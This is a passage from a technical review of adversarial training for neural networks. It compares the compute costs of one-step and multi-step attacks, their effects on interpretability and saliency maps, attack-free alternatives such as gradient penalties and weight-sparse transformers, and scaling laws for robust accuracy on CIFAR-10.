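| Ordinary | 1.2 hours | 0.7 hours | 17.7 hours | 8.4 hours |
| One-step | 2.9 hours | 1.1 hours | 39.8 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 7-step | 9.1 hours | 3.0 hours | 127.5 hours (estimate) | 38.8 hours |

On two GPUs, one-step training was about three times as fast as 7-step training, somewhat less than the factor of 4 expected from the K + 1 count. On eight GPUs, one-step training took about one and a half times as long as ordinary training. Goodwin and colleagues describe one-step training on eight GPUs as about as fast as ordinary training, but that is true only if ordinary training runs on two GPUs.

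They tested robustness with a 20-step attack and ten random restarts, over a range of budgets. The one-step networks had higher robust accuracy than the 7-step networks at small budgets and lower at large ones. Each network in this test came from the epoch with the highest accuracy under attack on held-out pictures, so the results would not show a collapse later in training, as in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Wong and colleagues had used a similar check to stop their runs before a collapse, measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training pictures.

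### Three visual tests

To inspect the features, Goodwin and colleagues looked at the network's second-to-last layer, whose outputs serve as its summary of a picture.

Feature visualisation means searching for the image that activates a neuron most strongly. Goodwin and colleagues did this by taking gradient steps from noise or a real image. The ordinary network produced images that looked like noise. The one-step network produced distinct patterns, which they judged "slightly less complex" than those of the 7-step network.

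Interpolation tests whether points between two pictures' summaries also correspond to sensible pictures. If R(x) is the network's summary of picture x, the program searches for the picture x that minimises

‖ λ · R(x₁) + (1 − λ) · R(x₂) − R(x) ‖₂

for several values of λ between 0 and 1. (The published formula has a minus sign between the first two terms, presumably a misprint, since with λ = 0 it would aim for the negative of the second picture's summary.) Both robust networks gave smoother transitions than the ordinary one.

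The last test applies very large perturbations to push a picture towards a chosen class, such as from turtle to crab. Goodwin and colleagues give 1,000 steps and ε = 500 as typical settings. Two pictures of this size can be at most 388 apart, so an ε of 500 sets no limit. With the ordinary network, the perturbed pictures still looked like the original class. With the one-step network, they resembled the target class, though they were "perhaps, slightly less distinct" than the 7-step network's.

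These results suggest that one-step training keeps most of what a person can see in a robust network's features, but the evidence is thin. Goodwin and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, without a score or independent raters who didn't know which network had produced each picture. They did choose the examples at random and call them representative.

For Restricted ImageNet, the robustness and feature tests used a 7-step network that Engstrom and colleagues had already trained and published. The small differences in the pictures could therefore come from the number of attack steps or from other differences between the two groups' training recipes. The two-GPU run of 7-step training never finished, so its time is an estimate. The eight-GPU run finished, but its best epoch came after 2.6 of its 38.8 hours, so something may have gone wrong with it.

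Shafahi and colleagues found that attacked pictures resemble the wrong class for free-trained networks too, but their comparison was smaller. They attacked a free-trained network and a PGD-7 network on the last nine pictures in CIFAR-10's validation set, using 50 steps and a budget of 30/255, nearly four times the training budget. They also plotted the loss around two pictures and found it similarly smooth for both networks, so the free-trained network's gradients don't seem to be misleading. Judging nine pictures by eye can show that free training doesn't destroy the resemblance, but not how much, if at all, it weakens it.

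### A test with a score

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) measured whether networks rely on shape or texture. An ordinary network can often recognise a cat by its fur alone, while people mostly use its outline. Zhang and Zhu repainted test pictures in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which destroys most of the texture and keeps the overall shape. They then took the pictures a network had originally classified correctly and counted how many it still got right after the repainting.

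The networks were ResNet-18s, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on either Tiny-ImageNet or Caltech-256, a set of about 30,000 photographs of objects. The adversarial training used either plain FGSM or 20-step PGD. The robust accuracies below all come from a 40-step attack at 8/255, whatever the training budget was.

| Training | Caltech-256, robust | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, repainted |
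|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 16.83% | 0.01% | 7.25% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 0.00% | 9.75% | 0.01% | 7.16% |
| PGD-20, 1/255 | 1.70% | 22.07% | 0.18% | 18.31% |
| PGD-20, 4/255 | 20.10% | 21.10% | 6.87% | 20.51% |
| PGD-20, 8/255 | 31.16% | 19.75% | 14.25% | 18.81% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 15.16% | 21.99% | 0.13% | 20.22% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 20.02% | 21.23% | 0.01% | 15.07% |

On Caltech-256, the one-step networks were less robust than the 20-step networks with the same budget, but did slightly better on repainted pictures. The undertrained network had roughly the same clean accuracy as the robust networks but did badly, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the robust networks' gains.

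More surprisingly, on Tiny-ImageNet the FGSM network with a budget of 8/255 kept about two-thirds of the improvement on repainted pictures that PGD-20 gave, even though it had no robustness left. Its lost robustness and its higher clean accuracy (66.2%, against 63.4% for the FGSM network with a budget of 4/255) are both typical signs of catastrophic overfitting. With a budget of 4/255, FGSM kept 98% of the improvement, although its robust accuracy was 0.13%, against 6.87% for PGD-20.

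This is the best numerical evidence that one-step training preserves something related to interpretability, and that the benefit can partly remain after the robustness is lost. But Zhang and Zhu trained only one network for each setting, so differences of a point or two mean little, and reliance on shape is only indirect evidence of interpretability. Their main comparison of saliency maps, in which the robust networks' maps followed the outlines of objects, used PGD-trained networks.

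Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) reported a less encouraging result in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small networks on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-attacked images with ε = 0.3, and found the input gradients only slightly more interpretable than those of ordinary networks. They used FGSM with large perturbations and no random start, the kind of training most prone to collapse, so the result may not apply to the repaired methods.

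### What happens to the features in a collapse

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They measured these features in a one-step network before and after it collapsed.

A classifier's last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features. Wei and colleagues list how much each feature contributes to the score of the correct class and average these lists over the attacked test pictures in that class. They then compare two classes by the cosine between their average lists. For example, if the features are wheels, a car roof and a cargo bed, and the lists are (2, 1, 0) for cars and (2, 0, 1) for trucks, the cosine is 0.8. If the contribution of wheels drops from 2 to 0.5 in both lists, the cosine drops to 0.2. The class attribution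 similarity is the sum of the positive cosines over all pairs of different classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, counting both orders, so the maximum is 90.

In multi-step training at 8/255, the score rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust epoch, then fell to 9.0 by the end. Robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 47.8%, then fell to 42.5%. In one-step training, the score also rose with robustness at first, but after the collapse it was 2.1, an average cosine of about 0.02. Wei and colleagues conclude that the network had lost almost all of its shared features.

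That conclusion may be too strong, because the test used attacked pictures, and attacks change a collapsed network's activations far more than a robust network's. The collapsed network might still have shared features on clean pictures and lose them only under attack. This would also explain why Zhang and Zhu's apparently collapsed network could still recognise shapes, since the repainted pictures had not been attacked. The score also measures only whether classes share features, not whether a person would recognise them.

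Two other studies looked at what a collapsed network uses instead. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), researchers added artificial patterns to the training pictures that predicted the class but that an attacker could partly overwrite. At first, an FGSM network learned to use these patterns gradually, as a PGD network does. After it collapsed, its accuracy on the patterns alone jumped. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect completely. It collapsed around epoch 6. One filter then grew much larger, and when they added noise to the picture, its output changed much more than the other filters' outputs did.

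All three results suggest that someone who wants a readable one-step network should use weights from before a collapse. The fall from 25.6 to 9.0 suggests that the stopping point matters in multi-step training too. The study by Wei and colleagues appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that measures the features of one-step networks. No comparison using sparse autoencoders or circuits seems to exist yet.

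### Could a small budget be enough?

Aggarwal and colleagues found that training with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 produced readable gradients. One-step training seems to be most stable at small budgets. If both are true, methods that use less compute may suit interpretability better than robustness, because someone who only wants readable gradients can keep the budget small enough for a single attack step to work well.

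One step should be enough at small budgets because the smaller the budget, the closer the network is to a linear model, for which FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. For example, if the slope of the loss along the attack direction raises it by 0.1ε, with ε in units of 1/255, and curvature lowers it by 0.005ε², then curvature cancels 40% of the expected rise at ε = 8, 10% at ε = 2, and 5% at ε = 1.

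A theorem in Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, fits this argument well because it describes training as the attack budget shrinks to zero. An ℓ∞ attacker with a tiny budget ε can change a network's output f by about ε · ‖∇f‖₁, where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient. Training against the attack therefore acts like a penalty on that sum, and such penalties tend to push many gradient entries close to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove that, as the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, from all the equally accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average of this sum plus a measure of the network's complexity. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. It assumes an exact attack, but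 FGSM is nearly exact for such small budgets.

Their experiments with deep networks gave similar results. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a small budget kept clean accuracy close to that of ordinary training but already made the gradients sparser, so fewer pixels accounted for most of the map. Published ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet showed the same pattern. Zhang and Zhu's results also support small budgets. With PGD-20, a budget of 1/255 did about as well as 8/255 on repainted pictures, or slightly better. In Wei and colleagues' multi-step training, a budget of 2/255 largely avoided the late loss of shared features.

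Other measurements favour larger budgets. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, scored gradients on CIFAR-10 by deleting the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest, training a new network on what remained, and measuring how much accuracy it lost. A good map should cause a large loss. They also ran the reverse test, deleting the lowest-ranked pixels. As the training budget grew, clean accuracy fell and the scores rose in every case except the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks in the reverse test. Because each test trains a new network, it measures whether the highlighted pixels carry information about the class, which isn't quite the same as whether the original network used them. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on Aggarwal and colleagues' judgement by eye.

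Lunk and colleagues also found that sparsity kept rising with the budget. They measured it with a score that ignores the gradient's overall size:

( √d − ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ ) / ( √d − 1 )

The sparsity score of a gradient with four entries is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0), 0.74 for (3, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1). Training against ℓ2 attacks did not raise this score, and larger ℓ2 budgets lowered it slightly. The recognisable pictures from the ℓ2-trained networks of Goodwin and colleagues therefore probably don't depend on sparsity. Sparsity and resemblance to the object are separate benefits of a map, and they may need different norms and budgets.

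The claim about stability also needs qualification. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) tested whether collapsed networks classify images by the perturbation itself. The researchers made FGSM perturbations using random wrong labels and measured how often the network predicted those labels. A network trained at 16/255 did so over 90% of the time, but one trained at 8/255 did so only about 40% of the time, so the damage is milder at the smaller budget. Networks can still collapse at small budgets. At 4/255, the network with the artificial patterns collapsed, and Zhang and Zhu's FGSM network for Tiny-ImageNet may have too.

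Nobody seems to have trained one-step and multi-step networks at budgets such as 1/255 and 2/255 and compared their interpretability scores. Such a test could use the measures in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, in which Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) scored maps for sparsity, for stability, and for whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network, and also asked 65 people to rate maps. Their adversarially trained networks all used 20 or 40 attack steps. On CIFAR-10, this training raised the sparsity score from 0.49 to 0.68, but it also made the maps less stable relative to the network's output, raising the instability score from 2.33 to 2.55. Multi-step training therefore doesn't improve every aspect of a saliency map, and a one-step network could be better on some measures and worse on others.

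If a small perturbation budget makes the loss nearly linear, multi-step training shouldn't need many steps either, which also limits the possible saving. By the K + 1 count, replacing PGD-2 with one-step training would save only a third of the computation.

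## Training for interpretability without an attack

Training with even a one-step attack takes about two-thirds more computation than ordinary training. Someone who mainly wants an interpretable network could skip the attack and add a term to the loss that rewards interpretability directly. Measuring the robustness of such networks also helps show whether training for interpretability makes them more robust.

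### Penalising the input gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks to minimise

L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)‖₂²

The second term is small when no tiny change to the input would alter the loss much, and λ sets its strength. Drucker and LeCun introduced this penalty in 1992 as "double backpropagation", named for the two backward passes it requires in training. The first computes the input gradient. Shrinking that gradient requires calculating how it changes with each weight, which is a second derivative. The second backward pass computes this by running back through both the forward pass and the first backward pass.

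With the penalty, the forward pass and the first backward pass together take as much computation as an attack step, or two forward passes. Differentiating through both takes roughly twice that, which brings the total to about six forward passes, compared with three for ordinary training. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured a factor of slightly more than 2 per batch. Their FGSM training took nearly 3 times as long as ordinary training, but it used both clean and attacked copies of each image. One-step training on attacked copies alone takes the computation of only five forward passes, so it needs no more than the penalty does.

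A network could also lower the penalty through overconfidence alone. In the two-input model with weights (2, −1), the loss gradient at (0.6, 0.5) is (−0.66, 0.33), and its squared length is 0.55. Multiplying both weights by 10 makes the model so confident that the squared length drops to 0.0004, but the decision boundary doesn't move, and FGSM with ε = 0.3 still changes the answer to "no". The networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez don't seem to have lowered the penalty this way, since they gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did.

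Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They attacked the networks with FGSM, a version of FGSM that aims for a chosen wrong class, and JSMA, which changes only a few pixels. The penalised networks did best against adversarial examples made for other networks and were more vulnerable when the attacker used their own gradients, which is the usual test today.

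The evidence on interpretability is more encouraging. The penalised networks' input gradients looked smoother and more sensible than those of the FGSM-trained networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez also showed adversarially altered digits to 11 people, using only digits that had fooled every network in the comparison. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the digits made with the penalised network and 2.0% of those made with an ordinary one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The human study was small and left out adversarially trained networks, so it can't show whether the penalty or adversarial training gives more interpretable results.

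A gradient penalty also ignores curvature, which matters a great deal in catastrophic overfitting. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts address this with a penalty based on a quadratic approximation of the attack:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

Here g is the input gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the slope adds 0.2 to the loss at the edge of the budget and curvature adds 0.3, a penalty on the gradient alone accounts for less than half of the increase. For a CIFAR image, H has 9.4 million entries, but finding the worst δ requires only the product Hδ. The difference between two input gradients gives an estimate of that product, so each refinement of δ takes about as much computation as an attack step. A penalty that includes curvature therefore takes less computation than PGD only if it needs fewer refinements than PGD needs steps.

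### Copying the saliency maps of a robust network

In *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues tested a gradient penalty called Jacobian regularisation against a stronger attack, PGD with 40 steps. This penalty applies to the gradients of the class scores instead of the loss, so a model can't reduce it just by becoming overconfident.

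Noack and colleagues compared it with their own method, which trains a network to match a set of target saliency maps. The loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the gradient of the correct class's score and the target map, and penalises the gradient's length. The best targets came from an adversarially trained network. To remove noise, they averaged that network's gradients over 50 noisy copies of each picture, and zeroed values close to the average.

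The table shows results for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used 7-step attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 80/255, or about 0.31.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, 80/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
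| Maps from a robust network, pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

Adversarial training scores best in every column except clean accuracy, where only ordinary training beats it. Jacobian regularisation gives reasonable robustness to small perturbations but almost none at the usual ℓ∞ budget. A stronger penalty raised its robust accuracy at 8/255 to 11.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 78.9%.

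The shuffled maps serve as a control. They contain the same values as the real maps in a random arrangement, so a network trained on them still learns to keep its gradients small. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.9% with the shuffled maps and 14.3% with the real ones, so the arrangement of the values matters.

It is less clear that the maps' readability matters. They come from a robust network, and copying them may just transfer some of that network's robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that the averaged maps, which look more sensible to people, usually worked better than the raw gradients. But averaging over noisy copies also captures how the robust network behaves around each picture, which could help regardless of readability. The method also needs an adversarially trained network to start from, so it can't save computation. Noack and colleagues say it isn't meant as a practical defence.

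### Aligned gradients without a robust teacher

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided this circularity by taking their target gradients from sources that had never involved adversarial training. Their loss is

L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f_c(x), g_c(x) ) ]

where the sum runs over all classes c, f_c is the network's score for class c, and g_c is the target gradient. The loss depends only on the direction of the gradients, and training uses only clean images.

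The simplest targets point from the current picture x towards a representative r of the class, so g_c = r − x. The representative can be an arbitrary training picture from the class, the average of all pictures in the class, or the one nearest to x. The most elaborate targets come from a diffusion model, which can estimate the change that would make a picture more typical of cats and the change that would make it more typical of pictures in general. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the second change from the first gives the direction that makes "cat" a more probable label.

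Ganz and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Towards one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the nearest picture | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
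| PGD-7, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| PGD-7, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Networks trained without attacked images gained real robustness, and gradient masking is an unlikely explanation because they were tested with AutoAttack. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best of them comes within about five points of adversarial training. Under the ℓ∞ norm it is far behind, and the true gap is probably wider than the table suggests, because the adversarial training baseline of 37.59% is weak. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training scored well above that with the same type of network, even without weight averaging.

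The method did better than adversarial training in two settings. On STL, which has only 5,000 training pictures, the diffusion gradients gave 43.5% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 28.3% for PGD-7. Even the class averages, which need no diffusion model, gave 33.7%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robust learning can need much more data, because the target gradients supply extra information about each picture. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer reached 61.0% under the ℓ2 attack with diffusion gradients, compared with 43.0% with ℓ2 adversarial training. However, the adversarially trained transformer's clean accuracy was only 72.8%, so a better training recipe might have closed much of the gap.

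Ganz and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients lead to robustness, and they found that a larger λ improved both. But with the simple targets, the robustness could come from smoothness, whether or not a person can read the gradients. The direction r − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², so a network that matched these targets perfectly in both direction and length would pick the class whose representative is closest. Such a classifier is very smooth, and its decision boundary between any two fixed representatives is flat. The networks match the targets only partly, or they couldn't reach 80% clean accuracy, but training still pushes them towards smoothness. One arbitrary picture per class worked about as well as the class average, which fits this explanation.

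The method is 2.13 times as fast as PGD-7 training and 6.14 times as fast as PGD-20 training. By the K + 1 count, it still takes 3.4 to 3.8 times as long as ordinary training, and longer than training with a one-step attack. Ganz and colleagues measured these times with one picture per batch, which leaves most of a GPU idle, so the ratios may differ in normal use. The diffusion model takes several more hours to train on CIFAR-10, though many classifiers can share it.

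### Attacking only the irrelevant pixels

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *SCAAT*, kept the attack but restricted it to the parts of a picture that shouldn't matter. For each training picture, the method does the following:

1. It computes the saliency map and selects the pixels with the lowest values, up to a share q of the picture.
2. It runs a four-step PGD attack that may change only those pixels, looking for the perturbation that changes the network's class probabilities most.
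3. It updates the weights to classify the clean picture correctly and to keep the two sets of probabilities close.
4. It raises q slightly if the network still classified the attacked picture correctly, and lowers q if not.

A picture that is mostly background therefore ends up with a large q, and a crowded one with a small q.

On ImageNet with ResNet-18, this took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, and clean accuracy fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%. The maps' Gini index, a measure of sparsity, rose from 0.455 to 0.601. With a single FGSM step, training took 1.4 times as long and the index was 0.578, so the shorter attack kept 84% of the gain. Judging by the number of passes, the two versions should need roughly 5 and 3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The measured ratios are probably lower because loading images takes up much of each run, so they may not hold on other machines.

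Xu and colleagues also report a large gain in faithfulness, meaning how well a map identifies the pixels the network uses. Their score divides the network's drop in confidence after scrambling the highest-ranked regions by its drop after scrambling the lowest-ranked ones. On ImageNet the score rose from 3.84 to 321, nearly all because the denominator fell from 0.085 to 0.001. This implies a numerator of about 0.33 before and 0.31 after, so the highlighted regions mattered no more to the network than before. On CIFAR-10 the numerator fell from about 0.48 to 0.17. The training directly teaches the network to ignore low-ranked pixels, so it is bound to do well on a test that scrambles them.

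Xu and colleagues aimed to produce better maps and do not report robust accuracy. The training attack does not change the important pixels, but an ordinary attack can, so there is little reason to expect much robustness against ordinary attacks.

### Networks with few connections

A more radical option is to build a network whose internal workings are simple enough to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand weights in the sparsest models. Each neuron was then connected to only a few others.

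The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the network was held at its average activation. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ones with no forced zeros) that predicted text equally well. This reduction is larger than the one Elimadi got from adversarial training in GPT-2 Small, but the tasks and the definition of a circuit were different.

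Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as dense models of equal capability. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes much less, about 9 times the computation of ordinary training. Unlike adversarially trained networks, weight-sparse models also require extra computation for every prediction.

The main reason is that GPUs are fastest on solid blocks of numbers and can't easily skip zeros scattered at random, so they waste work multiplying by zero. On an H100, the units that multiply solid blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the more flexible units perform only about 60 trillion. Skipping zeros on the flexible units could therefore be faster only when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, and Gao and colleagues found that in practice the threshold was below 1%. Training also takes extra computation because the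 program still computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, to select which weights to keep. Gao and colleagues expect better code to help but think weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

The researchers didn't measure robust accuracy, but they showed that a readable model can be easy to fool. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did start to close nested lists wrongly. Unmatched brackets in a code comment caused the opposite error. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar capability. Being able to read the circuit helped the attacker here, but it would equally help a developer find the flaw first.

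Later work has supported some of these results and questioned others. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights, had a language model describe when each one mattered, and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions were reliable for 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse weights are thus much easier to explain, but most still have no reliable short description. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but gives four lines of evidence that the search for small circuits finds ones that don't reflect how the model works. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits fail stricter tests of faithfulness.

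The extra computation has kept these models small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed for interpretability methods, uses models with five layers and a width of 256, trained on simple children's stories. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, weight-sparse training still needs substantially more computation than ordinary training, and it remains difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

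### Interpreting a network after training

Sparse autoencoders don't require retraining the network. An autoencoder that splits d activations into m features has about 2·d·m weights, so at 6 FLOPs per weight, training it takes roughly 12·d·m FLOPs per token. GPT-2 Small has 768 activations per layer. An autoencoder with 32 times as many features (24,576) takes about 0.23 GFLOPs per token to train, plus 0.25 for the forward pass that produces the activations. Training GPT-2 Small takes about 0.74 GFLOPs per token. Fitting an autoencoder to one layer therefore takes about two-thirds as much computation per token as training the model, and fitting one to each of the 12 layers takes about four times as much.

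The total also depends on the number of tokens. If the autoencoders need only a tenth as many as the model did, covering all 12 layers takes 40% of the model's training computation. But the computation grows in proportion to the number of features. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites reports of up to 34 million features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

Fitting an autoencoder after training doesn't change the network's weights, so the network's accuracy and robustness stay the same. An autoencoder may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a language model's behaviour can be described about as sparsely using the neurons in some of its layers as using autoencoder features. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's answers,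 with no additional training.

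## Scaling studies: what more computation buys

A trainer who saves computation on the attack can use it for a larger network or more images. Scaling studies estimate how much robustness that would add. Researchers train many networks with different amounts of computation, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the performance of networks that would take too much computation to train. Beyond the range of the experiments, the predictions depend heavily on which formula the researchers chose.

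The two main scaling studies of adversarial training, from 2023 and 2024, both used WideResNets and CIFAR-10, but their results imply quite different returns on extra computation.

### A nearly flat curve

For *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 networks, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10) and the number of epochs, and gave some networks a million synthetic images. The largest runs took roughly 100 times as much computation as the smallest. They divided this range into 19 bands, kept the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law:

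accuracy = C · FLOPs^0.01

Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise the best network in the study from 60.1% to 61.5%. Carbon emissions and electricity costs grow as computation to the power 0.95, so the same increase multiplies both by about 9.

The electricity figures come from repeated readings of each GPU's power draw, which makes them more reliable than the estimates by Hasan and colleagues. One large network needed more than 16 days on four GPUs. At 300 watts per GPU, plus the 58% that the researchers add for cooling and other overheads, that is about 730 kWh. The fits for electricity and carbon are close (R² = 0.95), as expected, because more computation takes more time and therefore more electricity, and the researchers calculated carbon from electricity at a fixed 566 grams per kWh.

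The accuracy fit is looser. Its R² of 0.76 means that the curve accounts for 76% of the variation among the best networks, and those networks varied little to begin with, since the curve rises by less than three percentage points over the whole range. Small differences in code can change accuracy by more than that. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network with 63.58% robust accuracy and got only 59.92%, even after carefully checking their code and settings. According to their curve, closing this gap by scaling alone would take nearly 400 times as much computation.

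A power law is also a poor choice for modeling accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. It rises without limit, so it can't show whether accuracy will level off. This matters little for the next tenfold increase in computation, but a lot for a long extrapolation.

The power law underestimates the performance of the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which used about 34 times as much computation as the largest runs in the 2023 study, by the FLOP formula given earlier. It predicts about 62%, but the network reached 73.71%. The most likely reason is that Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images, so their extra computation went into larger networks, longer attacks and repeated images.

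Another of their results supports this explanation. They trained a second model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its training settings. It relied most on whether the network was trained with synthetic data, which loss it used and how many weights it had, and less on the number of attack steps. This ranking depends on which settings the researchers tried, but it suggests that shortening the attack lowers robust accuracy less than shrinking the network or using less data.

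### Including the quality of the data

Bartoldson and colleagues also varied the number and quality of the images. The networks used for their formulas had between 6 and 316 million weights and trained on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, nearly always using each image only once. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images. A perfect generator would score 0, and theirs scored between 1.65 and 35.54.

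Their main formula, slightly rearranged, is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

L is the TRADES loss on the test set, and N and D are again the numbers of weights and training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as it sees more images. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Worse images raise the floor and shrink the second term, so adding more of them soon stops helping. To convert the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, the researchers fitted a straight line:

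accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For the record network, with 365 million weights, 500 million images and an FID of about 1.65, the three terms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. This gives a loss of 0.695 and a predicted accuracy of 73.6%. The network's actual accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives results about a point lower than this PGD attack. The prediction was therefore only slightly too low, although this network was trained on five times as many images as any network used to fit the formula.

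About four-fifths of the predicted loss is the floor. Ten times the computation, split well between network size and the number of images, would cut the rest by about a quarter and add 2.4 points of accuracy. Another factor of ten would add 1.8 points. The table shows the formula's predictions for even more computation.

| Training computation | Best current synthetic images | Perfect synthetic images (FID = 0) |
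|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the record network's | 80% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The often-quoted plateau near 90% therefore assumes both perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. With the generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had in 2024, the plateau is about 84%.

RobustBench entries for WideResNet-28-10 also suggest that the quality of synthetic images matters. A 2021 network trained with 100 million synthetic images has a robust accuracy of 63.38%, while a 2023 network trained with only 20 million images from a better generator has 67.31%. The two training recipes differ in other ways too, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

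The formula can also save computation. It implies that the network's size and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be about three times as large. By this measure, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% less computation by training a smaller network on more images. This saves less than shortening the attack, but it doesn't reduce robustness.

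The plateau is less certain than the predictions for the next few tenfold increases in computation. A formula with a constant term levels off by construction, unless the fit sets that term to zero. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a power law without a constant term. At 10²⁵ FLOPs with current images, it predicts a loss of 0.50, or 88% accuracy, compared with 80% from the main formula. A third formula, which treats data quality differently, predicts a plateau of about 87% for perfect images.

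### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times what the record network used, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong by several factors of ten, but the target would still be far out of reach without better methods.

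They estimated human accuracy at about 90% from a small experiment. AutoAttack made the record network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people classified the attacked versions of these images, and then the clean versions. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, got 44% of the 2,629 right.

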